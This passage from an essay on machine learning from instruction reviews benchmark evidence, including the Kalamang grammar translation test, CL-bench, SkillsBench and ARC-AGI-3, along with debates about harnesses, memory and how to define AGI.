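Kalamang is a language of Indonesian Papua with virtually no written texts, so language models had almost no chance to learn it in training. A linguist published a 500-page grammar of Kalamang in 2022, and Tanzer and colleagues (2023) used that grammar in a test called Machine Translation from One Book, in which a model receives the grammar and has to translate between Kalamang and English. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the materials also include a word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences. Tanzer and colleagues concluded that a model could learn to translate from such materials. Learning in this way sounds very much like what the instruction definition requires.

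A grammar book, however, contains both explanations ("the verb comes after the object") and example sentences with their translations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the two by hand and gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored Gemini's translations with chrF++, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many short sequences of letters and words a translation shares with a reference translation.

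| What the model received | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| A word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's example sentences and word pairs | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The whole book raised scores by 23.4 points for translation into Kalamang and 21.7 for translation into English. The book's example sentences, which make up less than a fifth of its text, did slightly better alone than the whole book for translation into English. The whole book was 3.6 points ahead for translation into Kalamang, but that lead shrank to 0.7 when Aycock and colleagues tidied up the examples and added a word-by-word analysis to each.

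The explanations alone doubled the score for translation into Kalamang. But they also contain Kalamang words, and the word list scored higher at about a ninth of the length. Aycock and colleagues could predict the score under each condition from the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the input. Once they allowed for this, the explanations gave no significant advantage. The model seems to have mainly looked up words and copied patterns.

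They got similar results for Nepali and Guarani, which appear in models' training data, but not very often. Gemini scored 26.6 when translating into Guarani with no help and 22.2 with a whole grammar book. They also trained a small translation model on the Kalamang example sentences, which took an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost exactly the same as Gemini with the book, so conventional training on labelled pairs worked about as well as reading on this test.

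Grammar did help a little when it was given as structured instruction, in the form of a list of features. Linguists have condensed descriptions of many languages into standard lists of this kind, which cover features such as word order and number of cases. When Aycock and colleagues added Kalamang's list to the example sentences, Gemini got up to 3 percentage points better at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones.

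I don't think this shows that the model was unable to learn from explanations, because the examples contain much of the same information. Anyone who sees enough sentences in which "the dog ate the fish" comes out as "dog fish ate" doesn't need to be told that the verb comes last, so an explanation may add nothing. But a model given only the explanations doesn't have enough vocabulary. A better comparison would give one copy of the model the word list and another the word list plus the explanations, without example sentences for either. Aycock and colleagues' main results don't include this comparison.

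The book is also a poor example of ordinary teaching. Its author wrote it to describe the language to other linguists, and most people would struggle to learn Kalamang from it. Tanzer and colleagues compared the models with a person who had studied the materials, but Aycock and colleagues point out that this person may have kept learning from the test sentences. The test had only 50 sentences in each translation direction, and they were short and easy.

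Later models score higher. Meta's *Llama 4* page gives the larger of two models scores of 54.0 for translation into Kalamang and 46.4 into English with half the book, and 50.8 and 46.7 with all of it. Adding the second half therefore lowered the score into Kalamang and barely changed the score into English. We can't compare these figures directly with Gemini's, because Meta probably used Tanzer and colleagues' original measure, which ignores word order. We also can't calculate how much the book helped without a score for the same model with no book. The grammar and the test have been public for years, so a newer model may have been trained on both.

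Findings for other languages are mostly consistent with those of Aycock and colleagues. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) reviews studies in which grammatical information didn't improve translation and asking the model to reason step by step made it worse. One difficulty was finding the right rule in the book. In *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a model given a short passage of Manchu grammar wrongly translated the marker of a direct object as "to". These studies all concern translation, where examples are unusually informative, whereas explanation is much more useful to a clerk who has to apply a warranty policy.

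### Invented laws and altered facts

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a situation closer to the clerk's. Specialists wrote 500 texts containing knowledge that models could not have learned in training, and 1,899 tasks that depend on it. A text might be the legal system of a fictional country, the syntax of a new programming language, a product manual or a table of experimental measurements. The specialists invented material, altered real facts and definitions, or drew on obscure and very recent sources. Each text and its tasks took them about 20 hours.

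Dou and colleagues removed the texts to check that the tasks depended on them. Without the texts, a model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks. With them, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best of the ten models, solving 23.7 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came second with 21.1 per cent, and the average was 17.2 per cent. Since the score without the texts is close to zero, nearly all of the score with them is instruction gain.

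A gain of about 23 points looks small, but the marking was severe. The specialists wrote an average of 16.6 yes-or-no requirements for each task, and an answer counted only if it met every one. Suppose a model had the same chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others. To get all of them right 23.7 per cent of the time, it would have to meet nearly 92 per cent of them:

```
0.917 ^ 16.6 = 0.237
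```

A model that meets one of a task's requirements is probably more likely to meet the others, so the real proportion is likely to be lower. But a model that solves a quarter of the tasks has clearly learned much more than a quarter of the lesson.

One task gives the model a manual for software that controls a fleet of delivery drones. A user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks by using a function that doesn't exist. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, but the procedure it wrote instead left out the compulsory request for airspace and didn't specify which drone to send or where. It met two of the four requirements, which suggests that it learned something from the manual but not enough to be trusted to send out drones.

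Dou and colleagues sorted the errors into overlapping types. Each model ignored something in the text in more than half of its failures, and misapplied something in 60 per cent or more. The better models ignored less but misapplied about as much as the others. Between a third and almost half of the failures included formatting mistakes in the answer, which are weaker evidence about learning.

The models did best where the text resembled a reference manual. Every model solved more than 29 per cent of the tasks that involved looking up and applying legal provisions. Legal advice, where the model has to decide who the parties are and weigh the evidence, was much harder, and one model scored more than 25 percentage points lower on it. Tasks that required finding an empirical law in data were harder still, and the models solved about 12 per cent of them on average. This is roughly the order we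 would expect if models handled structured material better than unstructured material.

The models failed despite having the information they needed. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5 per cent of the specifications it examined in CL-bench to the task or its text, most of them to explicit statements. It also tested twelve methods for helping models use a text and found that they did little better than supplying the whole text. *CLBench-V* (2026) extends the idea to charts, maps and scanned pages, and distinguishes between finding a fact, applying it and learning something new from it, which is the hardest of the three.

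CL-bench includes a kind of contrary instruction, because some of its texts change real facts. But Dou and colleagues don't report those tasks separately, so we can't tell whether models did worse when a text contradicted their training. They also didn't try irrelevant texts, although it is hard to see how those could help with most tasks.

Two other limitations matter more to the instruction definition. The specialists put everything necessary into the texts, whereas ordinary teaching has gaps, and there is no human score. Dou and colleagues suggest giving beginners the same texts and the same time to study them, which is the comparison the definition needs. Until somebody does this, 23.7 per cent could be far below what a person would manage or close to it. I suspect most people would fail many of the tasks too if a single omission counted as failure. The ten models are also all from 2025,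 and none is as capable as the best models of late 2026.

### Written procedures at work

Companies now teach their agents (models whose harness lets them do work on a computer) largely through text. A common format is the Skill, a folder containing instructions in ordinary language and sometimes scripts, templates or worked examples. The agent can open the folder when needed, without any change to its weights. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million Skills in public collections and tested whether Skills help agents.

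Li and colleagues used 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Most of the tasks would take a human specialist between one and four hours. They ran each of 18 combinations of model and harness on every task three times without Skills and three times with human-written Skills, and an automatic test checked whether each result was right. Contributors had to write Skills for a whole class of problems, and Li and colleagues rejected any that gave away the answer to a specific task.

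With the Skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, about a quarter of the possible gain. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest, rising from 51.5 to 67.3 per cent in one harness. The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smaller in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7), where models have presumably already learned most of the procedures.

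In one task, the agent had to identify monitoring stations on American rivers where flooding was a risk. Without a Skill, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and they passed 1.9 per cent of the time. The Skill named the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and explained how to calculate it, and the pass rate rose to 68.5 per cent. The models had very probably encountered that distribution in training, so they learned from the Skill that this task calls for it, which a new employee with a statistics degree would also need to be told.

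The 16.6 points don't measure how much written instruction helps in general. Li and colleagues wanted tasks that were much easier with a Skill, and they dropped those where a Skill made no measurable difference. They also chose Skills from the best quarter of those available, and they call the result an optimistic scenario.

In the ten tasks with the largest gains, Li and colleagues found that successful Skills often included a ready-made script with sensible settings, or the exact file format that the automatic test checked. Providing these is not teaching in the ordinary sense. A script is structured instruction, and running one takes much less understanding than following an explanation. To separate the effect of the scripts from that of the explanations, researchers would have to rerun the tasks without the scripts.

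Longer instructions did not help more. Skills of short or medium length raised the pass rate by about 20 points, and the longest ones by 0.7. This is weak evidence that length itself reduces the benefit, because only five tasks had Skills in the longest group. The harness also dropped the oldest material once the input exceeded about 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so some agents may have been working without the beginning of the instructions.

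The Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues found cases in which an agent abandoned a simple, working method for a more elaborate one that the Skill recommended. These cases happen to test whether agents follow instructions that conflict with their own approach, and they suggest that agents do so even when they would do better to ignore the instructions. But the evidence is thin, because the largest drop was only 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54.

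Li and colleagues also had three of the agents write Skills for themselves. In one session, the model studied the task and wrote instructions without solving it. In a fresh session, the model then tried to do the task using those instructions.

| Model and harness | No Skill | Self-written Skill | Human-written Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
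| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

If a model could write equally good instructions for itself, the human ones would only have reminded it of what it knew. The self-written Skills in the table made every agent worse, but that doesn't necessarily rule this out, because the failures found in a sample of the runs had little to do with the quality of the instructions. Li and colleagues found that under two of the harnesses, 10 of 12 agents had never opened the Skill. In other runs, writing the Skill had used up effort that should have gone into the task.

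When agents did use their own Skills, they sometimes followed mistakes that had been written down with confidence. One model wrote that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres, and the next session followed that instruction and calculated a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-written Skill had warned against this assumption. The example isn't clear-cut, though, because the test's maintainers later changed it to accept millimetres as well.

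So the table doesn't show whether the human-written Skills taught the models anything they couldn't have worked out on their own. Li and colleagues say they still need a test with irrelevant text of the same length, and the table doesn't replace that test.

Researchers are using SkillsBench to compare ways of improving Skills, but its tasks keep changing. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) used 87 tasks, of which only 79 were among the 86 in an earlier study, and some of those 79 had new instructions. Its scores therefore cannot be compared with the earlier ones. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) is a design for a more realistic test, in which an agent has to pick the right Skill from a whole library and may remember earlier work. The repair shop's clerk has a similar problem, since he has to know which of the owner's many rules applies to each customer.

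### "It is only following instructions"

Large language models seemed to acquire skills such as reasoning simply by getting bigger. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu and colleagues (2024) instead attributed these abilities to in-context learning, together with memory and knowledge of language. They argued that training a model to follow instructions lets it use in-context learning even when the user gives no examples. On this account, a model has no hidden abilities of its own and does well when somebody tells it what to do.

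How serious this objection is depends on the definition. It is serious under the knowledge definition, because a system that only carries out instructions is unlikely to find anything its instructor hasn't thought of. Under the task definition it hardly matters, since a correctly sorted ticket is correct whatever produced it. Under the instruction definition it isn't an objection, because doing new things after someone has explained them is the ability we are looking for.

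But a model can follow an instruction without learning from it. A model that can already translate into French learns nothing from being asked to translate a letter. Lu and colleagues explained how models perform on familiar kinds of task, so their account could be right without settling whether a model can learn an unfamiliar kind.

CL-bench and SkillsBench are better evidence on that question. They show that models can take in and apply rules that are new to them, and that written procedures help them with specialist work. The models of 2025 could rarely do this without leaving something out, and even GPT-5.5 failed a third of the tasks in SkillsBench when given a good Skill. Neither experiment included Astra. The clearest gains came from complete, carefully written texts, which in SkillsBench often had code attached. Neither experiment tested whether models can learn from a teacher who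 forgets things, gets interrupted and returns the next day with a correction.

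## Experiments on learning without instructions and on keeping what was learned

If the owner of the repair shop stayed at home, a bright clerk could still work out part of the job by looking at what was in each tray, sorting a few tickets by guesswork and seeing which ones came back with a complaint. Experiments with manuals and grammar books can't show whether a model could do the same, or whether it would still know a month later what it had learned. Much of the research on learning without a teacher starts from a definition of intelligence that doesn't involve a teacher.

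### Chollet's measure

François Chollet, a software engineer, proposed in 2019 to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues quote his definition in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). It has four parts besides skill. The scope is the set of tasks in question. Priors are what the system already has when it meets a task, whether from a programmer or from earlier training. Experience is what the system takes in while learning the task. Generalization difficulty is how far the test cases differ from that experience. A clerk who has seen only vacuum cleaners, for example, will find a dishwasher harder than another vacuum cleaner.

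In simplified form, the measure is

```
I = average over the tasks in scope of  (S × D) / (P + E)

S = skill reached on the task
D = generalization difficulty
P = priors that bear on the task
E = experience of the task
```

Chollet's full formula also weights tasks by their value and averages over the different courses of experience a system might have. He defines the quantities by the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do certain things, which nobody can calculate in general, so any figures have to be invented. Suppose two machines reach a skill of 0.8 on tickets of difficulty 0.5, and both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 10 more units of experience and scores (0.8 × 0.5)/(10 + 10), or 0.02. The other needs 190 more and scores (0.8 × 0.5)/(10 + 190), or 0.002. A third machine, whose developer had trained it on old repair tickets, might reach the same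 skill by starting with 190 units and needing only 10 more, and it would also score 0.002.

Like the instruction gain, this accounts for the machine that already knew the trade. But Chollet's formula treats the owner's talk as experience, the same as a pile of tickets. A machine that worked out the rules from ten tickets would score as well as one that got the same amount of information from her. The measure also gives little credit for following a complete lesson. If she spelled out every rule and exception, the test cases would contain almost nothing new, D would be close to zero, and even a perfect pupil would get a low score. The two definitions are closest when the teaching has gaps, because the pupil then has to generalize to fill them.

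### Puzzles, then games

Chollet published a set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, with his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old puzzles shouldn't help. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of a public competition in 2020 solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 per cent on the first set and 95.8 per cent on the second.

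The foundation doubts that such scores come entirely from learning on the spot. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the ones that work. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the right colour for each number in the grid, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. Such training raises P in Chollet's formula, but the published score doesn't subtract it.

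ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Each turn, it can press one of a few keys, undo its last move or, in some games, pick a square. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what counts as winning. The first level is easy enough that random play sometimes completes it, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced. The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". The games rely only on knowledge that almost everyone has, such as that objects persist and that things fall.

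By restricting the games in this way, the designers hoped to put people and machines on an equal footing in priors, so that the number of actions could stand for experience. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats the efficient use of actions and efficient learning as the same thing. For each level that a model completes,

```
level score = (human actions / model's actions)²
```

If the human figure is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25 per cent and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. A model can get a little extra credit on a level by beating people, but the total can't go above 100 per cent. Later levels count for more. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score, however long it takes.

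Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of them finished. The foundation means this when it says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games. A typical person may not be able to finish them all, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the 25 public games. The human figure for each level comes only from people who completed it, so those who got stuck don't lower the standard.

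Models scored very low at first. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best AI entry in a preview of the test was a small neural network that learned by trial and error and scored 12.58 per cent. The leading language models scored far lower when the full version came out, though on different games. The table gives scores on games that the foundation keeps off the public list.

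| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Keeps reasoning |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not stated |
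| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% | Not stated |

The November scores probably come from harnesses that keep the model's reasoning, because Astra's higher score appears on the same list. Smaller models still do badly. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, solved 81.7 per cent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but scored 2.6 per cent on the games, so skill at the puzzles is not enough to do well on the games.

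ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with its reasoning kept, used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to keep their earlier advantage in the number of actions needed. Astra made up a shorthand for each game and used it to take notes. For example, "Retract10 to2" meant shortening a particular coloured arm to length two.

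This bears on a worry about the instruction definition, that a machine might learn well from a teacher but be very bad at finding things out on its own. The best models of late 2026 have some ability to do so, at least in small worlds with fixed rules and a definite end. Developers may have trained them on games of the same general kind since March, and the foundation cannot rule that out, though it did require each game to differ substantially from the others and from existing video games.

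A high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that a model can be taught, because the test includes no teaching. To test that, we would have to give one copy of the model the rules of a game and let another copy discover them. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text games, includes such a comparison. The instruction gain is the difference in score between the two copies, so the baseline is a model that has the chance to explore. This is a stricter comparison than the ones with manuals, because a model that can quickly discover the rules has little to gain from being told them.

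### What counts as the system

Astra's two scores come from the same weights. The question is which of them describes Astra.

The dispute began with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, OpenAI found that the foundation's harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes that went with them, but it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest material once the input passed 175,000 characters, a limit that about 40 screens of 4,096 squares each would reach. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the model summarizes the earlier part of a long session and continues from the summary. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

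OpenAI argues that these settings are part of the system. It trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning and sells them that way. One could add that the human players remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. If the owner tested the clerk by making him forget his thoughts after every ticket, she would find out very little about how he learns.

One reason to count only the model is that a harness can hide how much its designers contributed to a score. When the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around a few of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and stayed at 0 on another. Most of the intelligence in the first result presumably came from the researchers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that an assembled system scored 99.9 per cent, whereas OpenAI is selling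 a model. The harness also made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the harness designed for OpenAI's models, well above its best score in the standard one.

A better argument for the lower score is that knowing what to write down is part of learning a job. The standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it writes, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. By that standard, Astra plays well but is mediocre at taking notes.

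In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet judges a harness by what it was made for. He rules out any harness built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as the tester reports them along with the cost. He admits that this makes comparisons between companies less even.

His rule also fits the instruction definition. A harness that contains a strategy for the games is a form of structured instruction. A memory that works the same way for games, repair tickets and tax returns contains no such help, and the owner would get it with the machine. So the 99.9 per cent fairly describes what Astra can learn in use, but it can't fairly be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. As TNW says, the fair comparison is with 62.7 per cent.

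In the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5 per cent with a little reasoning and 35.2 per cent with none, which suggests that performance depends a lot on memory. Without private reasoning, Astra may have put more of its thinking into the visible reply, which the harness kept.

### Three places to keep a lesson

The memory in these experiments lasts for one game, but the clerk's memory has to last for years. There are three places where a machine could keep what the owner tells it.

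The simplest place to keep what was learned is the input, if the harness gives the model the full record of the counter every morning. This avoids losing details in a summary, but the record keeps growing, and each model has an input limit. OpenAI notes that long inputs can also make a model somewhat worse before it reaches that limit. After a year of conversations, the remark about pumps would be one line among hundreds of thousands.

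Or the harness can store notes that the model writes and later looks up. Compaction does this automatically. Notes take few resources, and the owner can read and correct them. But somebody has to decide what will matter later. If the model writes "send pumps to maker" and leaves out that this applies only to pumps under warranty, it will repeat the mistake every day until the owner finds the note.

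The third place to store the lesson is the weights. Fine-tuning on what happened at the counter would let the lesson affect everything the machine did afterwards, without taking up any of the input. This is the closest of the three to how a person learns, but also the hardest to control. Training on new material can damage older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and nobody can find and delete a single wrong rule in the weights.

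Changing weights during a test works on a small scale. In test-time training, a system trains briefly on the examples it is given before it answers. Entrants in the foundation's 2024 competition used this method to reach 53.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, and the winners in 2025 reached 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 with a model of 4 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. But the system learns only to solve the puzzle at hand, so these results don't show that it can build on what it learns over months.

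One experiment with the games comes nearer to that. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an entry from May 2026 that carried changed weights from one game and level to the next and scored 63.1 per cent on the public games. Another entry from the same week scored 5.2 per cent. It was an existing agent that the foundation adapted to the games and allowed to use memory and run code. At first sight, changing the weights worked far better than keeping notes.

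The comparison is weak evidence, though. Entrants report their own scores, the two systems differ in more than where they keep their lessons, and anyone can study the public games beforehand. To show this last problem, the foundation released a program that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human players' moves. A convincing test would run three copies of one model on games that nobody outside the foundation had seen, with the copies differing only in whether they kept the full record, their own notes or changed weights.

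### Whether a model can be coached

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in 2025 that this gap matters more than most of the others. He had spent many hours trying to use language models for small podcast jobs, such as tidying transcripts. Their first attempts were often decent, but he couldn't help the models improve the way he would help an employee, by telling them what was wrong and letting them gradually learn what he wanted. A model might begin to catch on during a session, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended.

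He compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of children who have never held one. Each child tries to play, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next. No child will play well just from reading the instructions, however good they become. On this view, employees are valuable mostly for what they learn over months of practice and correction, and a model that starts afresh each time never builds that up.

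Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has a similar complaint. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* gives his list of problems he thinks researchers still have to solve before AGI, starting with continual learning. The others are memory over long conversations, reasoning that doesn't fail on simple points, and consistency. He made the list in April, before scores on ARC-AGI-3 jumped. Those scores are some evidence of progress on reasoning, but not on continual learning, because each game starts from nothing.

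The obvious reply to Patel is that the machine can keep notes. The clerk also looks up manufacturers' policies in a notebook, and nobody counts that against him. Astra learned each game without any change to its weights, so a machine can learn something new over hundreds of moves without changing them. Notes can also be programs. ARC Prize describes Astra playing a maze game in a harness that let it run code. Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then another when it met guards it had to fight, and a third for guards that moved about. A stored program can hold a procedure exactly, which a sentence often can't, and the machine can use it the next day without practice.

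How well the reply works depends on the lesson. A note is enough for the rule about pumps, if the machine finds it at the right moment. Nobody can write down the sound of a failing bearing, although the harness could store recordings. Patel's saxophone example is similar to the bearing. Much office work falls in between. For example, knowing which customers will accept "not worth repairing" without an argument depends partly on rules and partly on experience with many customers.

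There is also some evidence that models are not yet good at writing their own lessons. The agents in SkillsBench did worse with instructions they had written themselves, though often for unrelated reasons. Astra's lower score in the standard harness, where it relied on its own notes, fits this pattern. A manager could write and maintain all the notes instead, but then she would be doing part of the learner's job.

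A fair test would last longer than any of these. The owner would correct the machine for a month and come back in the summer with new tickets. Some would test the corrections, others would test related cases she had never mentioned, and the rest would test things the machine could do before she started, to reveal any damage to older skills. A machine with good notes should do well on the first group. If Patel is right, it will do badly on the second, where an employee would have improved without anyone telling him.

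The instruction definition needs a small amendment to allow for such a test. The definition requires the machine to stay the same, so that no engineer can adapt it to each job. The amendment would permit changes that the machine makes to its own notes or weights because of the lesson, since the lesson is meant to produce them.

### Speed of learning instead of generality

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, propose dropping generality from the goal and aiming for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system has it if it can learn to outdo people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure progress by how fast the system learns.

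Goldfeder and colleagues begin by denying that human intelligence is general. A program on an ordinary computer can play chess far better than Magnus Carlsen, so on their view he is brilliant only by the standards of a species that is bad at chess. They argue that people specialize in the kinds of task that mattered to their survival and don't notice the rest. Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have very little of any of these, so the principle is a poor guide to what people can learn.

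They then argue that a machine can't be best at everything either. A learning method does well on one kind of problem by making assumptions that fit that problem, and those assumptions will be wrong for other kinds. A system with limited resources that has to both predict how proteins fold and fold laundry will usually do worse than specialists at each task. So they expect a collection of systems, each adapting quickly within its field.

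The argument about Carlsen doesn't matter to the repair shop's owner, who wants a machine that can learn the jobs a person could learn. "General" is a convenient word for that, even if it flatters us. The argument for specialists is more serious, because if a collection of them is cheaper and better, she may never need one machine that can learn everything. But somebody would still have to decide which specialist to use for a job that mixes warranty law, customer relations and the sound of a bearing, and that decision takes some of the general ability the specialists were meant to replace.

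Like the instruction definition, the proposal gives learning more weight than a list of skills. But its standard is much higher, since the clerk would fail it. It also places no condition on who or what does the teaching. Goldfeder and colleagues expect more from training on unlabelled data, self-play and internal models that predict how the world will change. They doubt that systems which produce text one word at a time will meet the standard, because small errors build up over a long interaction. The ARC-AGI-3 results are some evidence against that doubt. Astra was still keeping accurate notes on one game after 700 screens, though the game's world was much more orderly than a shop.

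Goldfeder and colleagues say that definitions based on performance require an endless list of tests, while speed of learning gives a clear measure. But someone still has to choose the tasks used to measure speed, and they leave open which tasks count as useful. They also don't specify whether to measure speed in actions, money or some other unit. Astra learned the games about twice as fast as the median person when measured in actions, but its best run cost about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human players less than $20.

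## Test scores and paid work as evidence

Whether we measure a machine by how fast it learns or by what it can already do, someone has to choose the tasks. Advocates of the task definition have the most experience choosing them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety each have their own version, and a machine could satisfy one and fail the others.

### Which people, which tasks, under what conditions

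OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous" systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". According to Business Standard, this means a system must be good at many kinds of work and do it without a person directing every step.

The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs or to pay. Suppose an economy has three desk workers who earn $100,000 each and seven repairers who earn $40,000 each. A machine that outperforms the desk workers but can't do repairs can do most of the work measured by pay ($300,000 out of $580,000), but only three of the ten jobs.

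The charter also doesn't mention what the machine costs. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd takes the charter to mean that for almost any job, you would rather hire the machine than a person. This is stricter than the charter's wording, because a machine that did the clerk's job slightly better for ten times his wage would outperform him, but the owner of the repair shop wouldn't hire it.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single threshold with a scale of performance, and treats the range of tasks a system covers separately. An "emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most tasks, and an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. The next level is the 99th percentile, and the highest is outperforming everyone.

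Todd defends comparing AI with people who have the skill in question, arguing that employers don't hire randomly selected people for most jobs. Beating a random adult at Kalamang is easy because almost all adults don't know any of the language.

Morris and colleagues require a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning new skills, so their task definition already contains part of the instruction definition. But they don't list the tasks, and readers have reported different verdicts. Todd reports that the paper, even in its 2025 update, classified current systems as emerging AGI. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that it classified them as competent narrow AI and not as AGI at any level. Todd is right, since the paper's chart lists ChatGPT as an emerging AGI.

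What people and machines can do also depends on the conditions of the test. One of Todd's readers objects that human ability varies enormously with the tools and time allowed. A mathematician can do much more with a pencil than without one, and much more again with mathematical software. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports OpenAI's warning that it tested Astra in research settings or through its programming interface, and that the model may behave differently in ChatGPT, where it has other instructions and tools. ARC Prize found a large difference when it tested Astra under two harnesses.

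### Ten abilities at ten points each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to remove much of this vagueness in *A Definition of AGI*. They define an AGI as a system whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of "a well-educated adult", and they specify what to test.

Their list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. For about a century, psychologists have given people many mental tests and looked at which scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at repeating lists of digits also tend to be good at repeating lists of words, the two tests probably draw on a common ability. The theory arranges these abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Most of the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow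 it.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave 10 points to each of ten broad abilities and divided those points among narrower abilities. They count a system with all 100 points as an AGI.

| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
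| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list in one's head | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without making them up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognizing speech and rhythm | 0 | 6 |
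| Speed | Reading, reacting, moving a pointer | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total is 30 points higher than GPT-4's. Seven of those points come from reasoning, six from mathematics and ten from seeing and hearing, which GPT-4 could not do at all. Three abilities did not improve, and one of them, memory storage, stayed at zero.

The memory storage part of the test comes closest to the clerk and the pumps. In one sample item, the system has to format a balance sheet according to a standard mentioned earlier in the week. The reasoning part includes one point for adaptation, which requires the system to work out an unstated sorting rule from a tester who says only "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 got none of the 11 points for memory storage and adaptation combined.

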